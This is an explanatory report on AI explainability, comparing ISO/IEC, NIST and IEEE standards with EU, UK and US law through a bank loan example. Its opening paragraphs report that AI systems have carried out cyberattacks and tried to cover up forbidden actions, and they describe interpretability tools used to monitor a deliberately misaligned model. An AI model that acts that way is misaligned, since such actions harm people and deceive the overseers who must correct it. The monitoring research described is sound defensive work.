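Anthropic has gone in a different direction from Goodfire. Amodei, its chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. The company's interpretability team pursued that aim for years, but in a statement of 3 December 2026 Lindsey said that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. It dropped ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it can measure its progress.

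Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that required investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what was going on inside the model when it acted, and its written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to that. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have found workable ways to translate its internal activity into text.

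This also changes what counts as success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their translations by giving them to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents did better with the translations than without them, sometimes even when they had no access to the model's training data. A result like this shows that the translations help to find a planted fault, which is what monitoring requires. A rejected loan applicant would need each sentence of an explanation to be true, which this test doesn't establish.

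These translations fit easily into the old categories as post-hoc, local and model-specific. Saliency maps belong to the same class, although they mark pixels, while a translation can describe a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

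## What do the formal standards on explainability say?

A bank that buys a model, or an auditor who inspects one, needs a fixed text to refer to. The main standards bodies writing such texts on explainability are ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE, and NIST, the US government's measurement institute. Between 2021 and 2025 they published five documents on explainability or the related subject of transparency. IEEE has been working on a sixth since 2021.

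### What can a product be tested against?

These documents are of several kinds. A principle names a quality to aim for. A guide describes options and helps readers choose among them. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when there is not yet enough agreement for a full International Standard. A requirements standard lists conditions, usually marked by the word "shall", that a product must meet before anyone can claim it complies.

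Some invented wordings for the bank from the introduction show the difference:

| Kind of statement | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | Rejected applicants should get explanations they understand. |
| Guidance | Counterfactuals often suit rejected applicants; feature scores often suit developers. |
| Requirement | The system shall give every rejected applicant a counterfactual that changes only facts within the applicant's control. |
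| Requirement with a threshold | Of the applicants who make the change and reapply within six months, the bank shall approve at least 95%. |

An auditor can check the last two against the bank's letters and records. No auditor can fail a bank on the guidance, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the bank follows the principle.

ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard on transparency, defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated that such a requirement is fulfilled. A technical specification may contain requirements and an International Standard may contain hardly any, so a document's type does not show whether it contains requirements to attest to. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and an attestation by itself gives no legal guarantee.

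### ISO/IEC's vocabulary for explanations

TS 6254 is the most detailed of the documents. ISO/IEC published it in September 2025, about ten months after the due date in the catalogue. Its stated purpose is to help people comply with regulations, whether these use the word "explainability", "interpretability" or another term. ISO/IEC sell the full text, which is about 65 pages long. The free sample of the published edition contains the introduction, the definitions, the overview and the beginning of the clause on stakeholders. Only the headings of the other clauses are free.

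ISO/IEC split "black box" into two terms, which clears up some of the confusion described in earlier sections. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box is one that is not intrinsically interpretable. If the bank keeps its decision tree secret, the tree is a closed box but not an opaque one. A large neural network with published weights is the reverse. To be intrinsically interpretable, a model must have a structure that people can understand as well as inspect, and ISO/IEC remark that models with millions of parameters usually do not.

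In TS 6254, a cause can be the value of a factor or its interaction with other factors. By this definition, the cause of the loan refusal is the combination of low income and high debt, which the two separate SHAP scores obscured. Low income alone still counts as a rationale.

ISO/IEC define behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Suppose a clerk applied the LIME formula from the introduction to every applicant, although LIME is not designed for that. The formula gives people with low income and low debt 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, so the clerk would expect a refusal, but the tree gives them 0.80 and approves them. They make up one-sixth of applicants, so the formula leads to the same decision as the tree for five-sixths.

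Behavioural accuracy is a weaker condition than faithfulness. The second bank's tree, which starts with the question about debt, would have perfect behavioural accuracy as an account of the first bank's decisions, although it has the questions in the wrong order. None of the 30 definitions in TS 6254 covers faithfulness.

### Who needs an explanation, and when?

ISO/IEC list ten groups with an interest in explanations: AI users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects (the people affected by a system) and authorities such as regulators. They say that the groups overlap. In the loan example, the clerk is an AI user and the applicant is an AI subject, but ISO/IEC also give a loan applicant as an example of an end user.

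The same person can want different explanations at different times. For example, a judge may first have to decide whether to use a bail risk score at all, and later want to know how reliable the score is for one defendant. AI users may also want explanations to justify their own actions to others, or to learn about the subject, as a biologist might when looking for the causes of an illness.

Developers benefit most from an explanation of a model's inner workings because they can change the model. An applicant may not understand such an explanation and can change only the facts in the application. ISO/IEC therefore allow explanations that focus on facts the applicant controls and that put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the model's inner workings.

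This is sensible as long as the chosen facts really affected the decision. But a loose reading would also permit citing the missed payment from the introduction, which was easy to understand and within the applicant's control but did not affect the model's output. A bank whose model relied on embarrassing factors could use that reading to avoid disclosing them.

TS 6254 also covers the stages of the system's life cycle: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. For development, validation and deployment, ISO/IEC distinguish building, testing and installing the explainability component from using explanations to improve the stage itself. In the bank's case, the component might generate the refusal letters, while explanations used during development could reveal, for example, that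 the model relies on postcodes.

ISO/IEC give the later stages little space. They devote about two pages to evaluating the explainability component, but cover deployment, operation, continuous validation and re-evaluation on a single page. That seems too little for a model that the bank retrains every month. An applicant who was told to reach an income of £30,000 may return to find that the new model requires £32,000. The retirement stage matters too, because applicants may challenge decisions after the bank has replaced the model that made them.

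### A taxonomy that starts with the audience

The taxonomy in TS 6254 has four parts: explanation needs, forms of explanation, technical approaches and technical constraints. The table applies most of the taxonomy's headings to two people in the loan example.

| Heading in TS 6254 | Rejected applicant | Developer at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | None in machine learning | High |
| Scope of information | One decision | The whole model |
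| Completeness | One or two causes may be enough | All causes |
| Depth | Facts in the application | The model's internal steps |
| Explicit or implicit | Explicit: a letter states the reason | Implicit: the developer reads the tree |
| Form | Textual | Structured or numeric |
| Technical approach | Post hoc, such as a counterfactual | Inherently interpretable model, error analysis |
| Constraints | Must fit into a letter | Needs access to the model |

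Several of these headings correspond to dimensions that Speith recommended. "Scope" can distinguish local from global explanations, and the forms resemble Vilone and Longo's output formats. One constraint, the "genericity" of a method, appears to be the old distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. ISO/IEC begin with what the audience needs, whereas most academic taxonomies begin with the method. The ISO/IEC order suits a bank better, because a bank knows who its applicants are before it chooses software.

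The catalogue of methods follows the four technical approaches. It gives the most space, about nine pages, to post-hoc methods, and treats local and global methods separately. It then covers inherently interpretable components, divided into legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge.

The first approach, empirical analysis, is missing from most academic taxonomies. It includes error analysis, specially built test datasets and ablation, in which developers remove part of a system and measure what changes. The bank might compare error rates for younger and older applicants, or run the model without debt figures. ISO/IEC can count this as explainability because their definition of behaviour includes statistical properties of all of a system's decisions. But with a definition this broad, a developer could claim to have worked on explainability after doing little more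 than ordinary testing.

The last approach covers systems designed so that their tasks or outputs make them easier to follow. One entry, "rationale generation as auxiliary output", seems to fit language models that give reasons along with an answer. The label may overstate what these models provide, since the hint experiments in the previous section showed that such reasons often omit what influenced the answer.

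### The limits that ISO/IEC acknowledge

TS 6254 ends with an annex on concerns and limitations. ISO/IEC (2025) listed the annex's sub-headings in a March 2025 draft, but not in the contents of the published edition. The annex begins on page 61 and ends before page 65 in both versions, so it probably changed little.

The first group of concerns is cognitive bias. A clerk who already believes that debt causes most refusals would show confirmation bias by noticing only the explanations that mention it. An applicant who reads the SHAP scores as two separate penalties would be over-interpreting them. A third heading, "abhor a vacuum", presumably refers to people's tendency to invent reasons where an explanation leaves a gap.

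The draft also has a part on excessive persuasion and how it interacts with people's expertise. An explanation can be so convincing that a clerk stops checking whether the decision is right. This is a problem for anyone who measures explanations by how much confidence they inspire, and ISO/IEC themselves list greater confidence in a system among the objectives of explainability. Other headings cover security, privacy and information overload.

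### NIST's four principles

NIST takes a firmer line than ISO/IEC on whether an explanation has to be true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system meant to be explainable should satisfy four conditions:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands them.
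- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The first principle deliberately sets no standard of quality. A letter that gave the missed payment as the reason would satisfy it, and would probably satisfy the second, since applicants know what a missed payment is, but it would fail the third, explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues separate this from decision accuracy because a system can explain a wrong decision accurately or a right one inaccurately.

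The second and third principles can conflict. A full account of a neural network's computation would be accurate but useless to most applicants. Phillips and colleagues accept simple explanations where the audience needs them, and give the example of forecasters who warn people to act without explaining how they detected a tornado. Their position therefore differs from TS 6254 partly in emphasis, but an explanation that omits detail is easier to defend than one that names the wrong cause.

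The fourth principle, that a system should respect its limits, fits less well with the others because it is good safety advice even for a system that gives no explanations. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a bird classifier could reply that there is a bird in the picture but the image quality is too low to identify it. That reply is both an answer and an explanation. But a loan model that returned only an error for unusual applications would also respect its limits, without explaining anything.

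Nobody can certify a product against these principles as they stand. Phillips and colleagues write that measures of explanation accuracy are still under development and that work continues on measuring whether an explanation is meaningful. NIST presented the 2020 draft as a way to stimulate a conversation and received comments from, among others, the software company Workday and Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army research site. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to the final report.

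Such documents can quickly go out of date. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a conversation about its decisions in which both sides asked questions. Language models can now do this, but their answers may fail the third principle.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Of the formal standards, IEEE 7001-2021 comes closest to a test that a product can pass or fail. IEEE (2021) lists it as active and offers the text for free. It covers autonomous systems, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the final draft by members of the drafting group, explains their reasoning.

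"IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency" defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The paper defines explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition, under which a system can also be explainable to its developers.

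The standard has five stakeholder groups: end users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level above 0 has a requirement, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably meets it. The table gives the first four levels for two groups, as drafted for robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
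|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording device |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation | A data logger made for the system |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" | A logger that follows an existing standard |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if …?" | A logger that also records reasons for high-level decisions |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but a designer may give end users the visualisation instead of the manual. The first level for the public requires a system to identify itself as a machine at the start of an interaction. Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests.

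The minimum for compliance with IEEE 7001 is very low. A system need only reach level 1 for one group, so a robot with a manual would qualify. The drafters say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that manufacturers should report the level for each group. The requirements are testable, but the standard does not set how transparent a particular system, such as a bank's loan system, should be. The drafters leave that choice to an ethical risk assessment, and refer to a British standard, BS 8611, for how to do one.

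It also has no obvious place for a rejected applicant, who is more than a bystander but is not the end user, because the end user is the clerk. ISO/IEC's category of "AI subject" fits the applicant better.

The presence test also has a weakness, because an assessor who checked only for the presence of answers would miss false ones, even though the definition requires honest information. This matters more now than in 2021, when the drafters worried that levels 3 and 4 required techniques that hardly existed. A language model attached to a robot can now answer any "why" question fluently, so almost any manufacturer can produce something that looks like level 3.

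The drafters acknowledged other difficulties. They disagreed over whether a system should only keep a log or also interpret it, since interpretation could introduce errors. They asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand what the parts do together. They also cited evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model. Their two worked examples, a teddy bear called RoboTED and a hospital vacuum cleaner, are fictional, so they illustrate the procedure but do not show how it works on a real product.

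### Guidance on methods and on disclosure

IEEE also has a guide to the methods, IEEE 2894, which it approved in February 2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as a blueprint for building, deploying and managing machine learning models with XAI. It covers the definition of XAI, the types of method and the situations each suits, and how to evaluate performance. An earlier abstract, still on StandICT.eu, included measurable ways to evaluate accuracy, privacy and security, but the final abstract mentions only performance evaluation. As a guide, IEEE 2894 suggests approaches and does not impose a pass mark.

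ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, concerns what an organisation discloses about a system. It sorts the information into four levels:

- the context, such as effects on workers and the environment;
- the system, including its intended and precluded uses;
- the model, including the algorithm and how developers built it;
- the datasets, including their origin and known biases.

The levels are modular, so a company that builds a loan system on someone else's general-purpose model can refer to that model's documentation and add its own pages on the finished system.

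Transparency in this sense differs from explainability, and ISO/IEC exclude it from the scope of TS 6254. If the bank published the origin of its training data, its error rates and its energy use, the disclosures would help a regulator more than an applicant, who would still not know why the model refused the loan.

ISO/IEC 12792 is a full International Standard, but ISO/IEC state that its elements may not apply to every system. For example, disclosure may be inappropriate if source code is proprietary, and organisations may weigh costs against benefits. An auditor could check whether a company uses the taxonomy correctly in its documentation, but the company has wide discretion over what to leave out.

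### When does a system count as explainable?

None of these documents sets a threshold for calling a system explainable. IEEE authorised a project, P2976, on 10 February 2021 to define the mandatory and optional requirements that a method or system must satisfy "to be recognized as explainable". The standard would have two grades, partially explainable and fully or strongly explainable.

The authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), noted that many products already claimed to be explainable but that no standard existed for classifying them. It described NIST's draft principles as the nearest equivalent, but less technical and "not a formal standard". The plan included XML schemas (templates for machine-readable files) so that developers could describe the requirements in a common format and move AI systems between programs. About twenty people were to take part, and they expected to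 ballot a draft in January 2024 and finish that July.

They missed both dates. In July 2024, AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI*, an entry on a site that tracks AI standards, still listed the project as "pre-draft". The authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2025, and a committee of IEEE SA (2025), the association's standards arm, recommended extending it to 31 December 2027 and changing the project's terms. IEEE SA approved the change on 4 November 2025, listing P2976 as a modified project rather than a new one.

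The new title is IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and the scope no longer includes XML schemas. This looks like an improvement, because moving systems between programs has little to do with whether people can understand them. In June 2026 IEEE still listed P2976 as an active project, with no published standard. The working group showed little outward sign of activity. Its site, IEEE's *P2976 XAI*, listed no upcoming events in late April, and the group's IEEE home page still had the old title and scope in June.

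The remaining task is the hardest. The bank's short tree would presumably count as fully explainable. A neural network with LIME attached might count as partially explainable, since it supplies reasons, but Rudin would object that an unfaithful explanation should not count. To settle this, the committee would need to set a minimum degree of faithfulness and agree on how to measure it. It would also have to specify an audience, because a grade that is right for the system's developers could be wrong for its customers.

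### The documents compared

| Document | Central definition | Intended user | Testable requirements | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles, 2021 | An explainable system gives reasons that are meaningful and accurate, and respects its limits | Researchers, developers, policymakers | No | None |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Explainability is transparency for non-experts | Designers, manufacturers and operators of autonomous systems | Yes, present or absent | Level 1 for one group |
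| IEEE 2894-2024 | XAI makes AI results more understandable to people | People who build and manage models | No, a guide | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | A given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour | All stakeholders | Mainly guidance | None in the public text |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Transparency means that stakeholders receive relevant information | Any organisation involved with an AI system | Limited: a taxonomy, applied selectively | None in the public text |
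| IEEE P2976, unfinished | To be decided, with partial and full grades | Researchers, developers, designers | Planned | Implied by the grades |

A bank that wanted to use all of these standards could start with TS 6254 to work out who needs which explanation, then choose methods using IEEE 2894 and document the system under ISO/IEC 12792. It could use IEEE 7001 to check which kinds of transparency were present. None of the standards would let it determine whether an explanation was faithful enough to send to an applicant.

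### Are the standards in use?

There is little evidence that these standards have been adopted. In the clearest case, the European standards body CEN formally adopted ISO/IEC 12792 without changes, which obliged the national bodies of 34 countries to make it a national standard by May 2026. Slovenia's edition is dated 1 January. Companies remain free to ignore the standard, and adoption alone does not give it legal weight under the EU's AI Act.

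IEEE 7001's drafters said in advance that the signs of its success would be use on real systems and the development of more specific versions for fields such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles. Its use is hard to measure because manufacturers can assess their own products and don't have to publish the results. TS 6254 was published only in September 2025, and its price may prevent small companies and students from reading it, whereas they can read IEEE 7001 and NIST's report for free.

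A mention in a research paper is weak evidence that a standard is being used. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (June 2026), a survey on mobile networks, calls P2976 IEEE's "foundational standard" for XAI and credits it with defining types of explainability, fidelity and usability. By then IEEE had published only a project page for P2976, not the standard itself, and the project's official scope mentions neither fidelity nor usability.

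## What do laws require, and which standards support them?

A bank can choose whether to follow the ISO/IEC and IEEE documents, but it must obey the law. In the European Union, the AI Act and the GDPR matter most for its loan model. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate lifts or toys. The GDPR protects people whose personal data an organisation uses. Both laws impose duties that people loosely call "transparency", though some of these duties entitle a rejected applicant only to a notice.

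### Notice, instructions and explanation

Under the AI Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the bank bought its loan model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Duty | Owed by and to | In the loan example | Main EU provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Provider or deployer, to the person | "A computer model assessed your application." | AI Act, Articles 26 and 50 |
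| Information for interpreting the output | Provider, to the deployer | "The output is an estimated probability, and it is less reliable for self-employed applicants." | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer, to the person | "With an income of £30,000 you would have got the loan." | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Article 15 |

Article 50 contains the best-known duty to give notice. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition. The article covers the bank's chatbot but not its loan model, because applicants never interact with the model. The loan model falls under Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Annex III of the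 Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

### What the bank must receive from the provider

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

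Two items in the instructions concern explanations: the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. Both are required only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation feature may have nothing to report under the first. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association VDE, says Article 13 requires clear explanations, which goes further than the text. It also defines transparency as the accessibility of the algorithm and its data, but access to these would not tell the bank's clerk how to interpret an output of 0.20.

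Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account but does not require any particular tool. These explanations are meant for the people overseeing the system, and the person affected by a decision may never see them.

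### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives the applicant a right against the bank. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- the bank based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
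- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already provides the same right.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention challenges, but BEUC's reading is supported by one of the Act's recitals, which describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

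The last condition could make Article 86 largely redundant. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued that the new right adds little if the GDPR already contains one, but could still prove useful. It is most clearly useful when a person makes a decision with a model's help, such as a clerk who weighs the model's output against other evidence. Article 86 applies to such decisions, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing.

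### What the Court of Justice decided in C-203/22

For years lawyers disagreed about the scope of the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it covered only general information about how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. The Court of Justice took a broader view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

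The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged CK's creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment. CK asked the agency for the logic behind the assessment, and the agency cited trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK enough information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to act, saying the agency had by then done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

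The agency had not made the final decision, but this did not exempt it from the rules. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court had already held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender or other business draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rules simply by having a clerk sign a decision letter based only on the score.

In C-203/22 the Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. An organisation must still provide the explanation when its model is complex. For credit profiling, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led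 to a different result.

An organisation can no longer refuse outright to disclose information that it considers a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

### Would the loan explanations pass?

The Court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not prescribe any technique. An applicant can check the other explanations against the counterfactual by asking what each implies about the effect of a change. The bank approves applicants with an output of at least 0.50, and this applicant got 0.20.

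| Explanation | If the debt fell to £10,000 | If the income rose to £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, read as separate penalties | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, refused | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, just approved |
| LIME's formula | 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, refused | 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, approved |
| Two counterfactuals | Approved | Approved |
| The model itself | 0.80, approved | 0.80, approved |

The applicant would conclude from the Shapley values that paying off debt was pointless, when repaying £5,000 would have secured the loan. The values don't answer the question the Court considered useful. A bank that sent only the two scores would probably fail the test, and adding the formula behind them would make the letter worse. But the scores identify the data that mattered, so they could be part of an adequate answer.

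A counterfactual does better, but a single one may not be enough. "You would have got the loan with an income of £30,000" is true, but the applicant would not learn from it that debt counted. With both counterfactuals, the applicant knows everything about this small model that affects their case. With a model that uses a hundred facts, two counterfactuals could leave most of the procedure unexplained, and the bank would also need to describe the main criteria. The counterfactuals must also come from the real model. One calculated from LIME's formula would describe a procedure the bank never applied. The missed-payment explanation from the introduction fails for the same reason.

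The bank needs no special method to give the best explanation here. It could write, "We refuse applicants who earn less than £30,000 and owe more than £10,000." That sentence gives the actual rule and contains both counterfactuals, which is a practical argument for Rudin's readable models. A national court would still have to decide whether a particular letter was adequate, because the Court of Justice only interprets the law and leaves the referring court to apply it.

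### When do the AI Act's duties apply?

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were ready, with fixed final deadlines. Lawmakers kept the deadlines but dropped the link to readiness. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. According to its recitals, the delay was due to missing standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

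| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |
| Article 50 notices | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but probably without effect yet |

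Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

A transitional rule in the amended Article 111 creates a further obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every loan model now in use from Articles 13, 14 and 86. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably lose on this point. The GDPR right has no such exemption, so it is the better basis for a challenge by anyone refused credit by an automated system.

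A model that reached the market in November 2027 could be exempt from the new duties for years. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market, it may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. They don't settle whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change in design, which matters a good deal to a bank that retrains its model that often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

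### How harmonised standards work

Articles 13 and 14 are too general for an engineer to test a product against, and the EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it in a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard fits the law and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal.

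Only the citation gives the standard legal force. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, and according to the European Commission, the burden is then on the authorities to show that the product breaks the law. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then prove their compliance themselves. An annex in each standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

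The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Explainability is not one of them, so any requirements on explanations have to fit under another heading, most naturally transparency or human oversight. The presumption covers only a provider's duties, such as those in Articles 13 and 14, so no standard will give a bank a presumption that its letters to applicants satisfy Article 86 or the GDPR.

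The drafting ran late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in October 2025, with the aim of having the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry would skip the formal vote. Under this procedure, comments from the enquiry go into the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

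The enquiry on prEN 18286, a standard for quality management, ended in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee revised the text, and by July Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed it as published. No other requested standard on that list had been published.

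### Where did the transparency requirements go?

The requirements closest to explainability are in prEN 18229, a series called the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The committee rearranged the series during 2026, so older descriptions are misleading. In February, ETUC still described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), listed a Part 3 on both transparency and human oversight. The committee has since made logging Part 1, transparency Part 2 and human oversight Part 3.

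Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. The sample in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, an online standards shop's page, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers must choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and risks. If a harm would be irreversible, they must keep the logs until people can identify the harm.

Explaining a past decision sometimes requires logs. If an applicant complains in June about a refusal in January, a bank that retrains its model every month needs to know which version made the decision and what data it received. However, the draft defines traceability as the ability to check that a system worked as the approved version should. Logs could meet this definition without recording why an applicant was refused.

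Part 3 followed in the summer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's contents list for the draft, has headings on reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on testing for automation bias and on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. Clause 5.6, on the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, is about a page long and deals with support and training for the people who oversee the system. The German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN.

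Part 2 is the most relevant to Article 13. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is intended to provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. VDE still described it as a draft on 3 November 2026.

None of the published scopes or headings in the series names an explanation method. The detailed clauses could still recommend one, but they are unlikely to make SHAP or LIME compulsory, since the standards have to suit systems as different as a loan model and a facial recognition camera. Naming a method would also do little to ensure quality, as the loan example shows. A requirement to test explanations against the model would be more useful. For instance, a provider could be required to make the change that a counterfactual proposes and confirm that the decision flips.

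iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for Part 1, well after the target of late 2026. Publication then would leave six months before the duties for credit systems begin, and the Commission must review the standard in that time. Providers may have to start their compliance work from the drafts.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The old Article 22 allowed significant decisions based solely on automated processing only when a contract required them, the law authorised them, or the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Tight limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about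 health or ethnicity.

In return, an organisation must provide safeguards by informing people about the significant automated decisions it makes about them and letting them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so it is still solely automated if a clerk approves every output without reading it.

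The new articles don't specify what information an applicant must get about a refusal. A letter saying that a model made the decision and explaining how to appeal might satisfy them. An applicant who wants the reasons can still make an access request under Article 15, which still requires meaningful information about the logic involved. C-203/22 does not bind British courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

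The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026, separate from its older guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how to explain AI decisions. The government also plans to have the ICO write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code would carry more weight than guidance because courts must consider it where relevant, though breaking it would not in itself be unlawful. Until the code exists, a British bank can be less sure than an EU bank of what a refusal letter must contain.

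### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough.

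The official commentary on Regulation B is more detailed than any of the European texts. The reasons a lender gives an applicant must relate to factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant would find them odd. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

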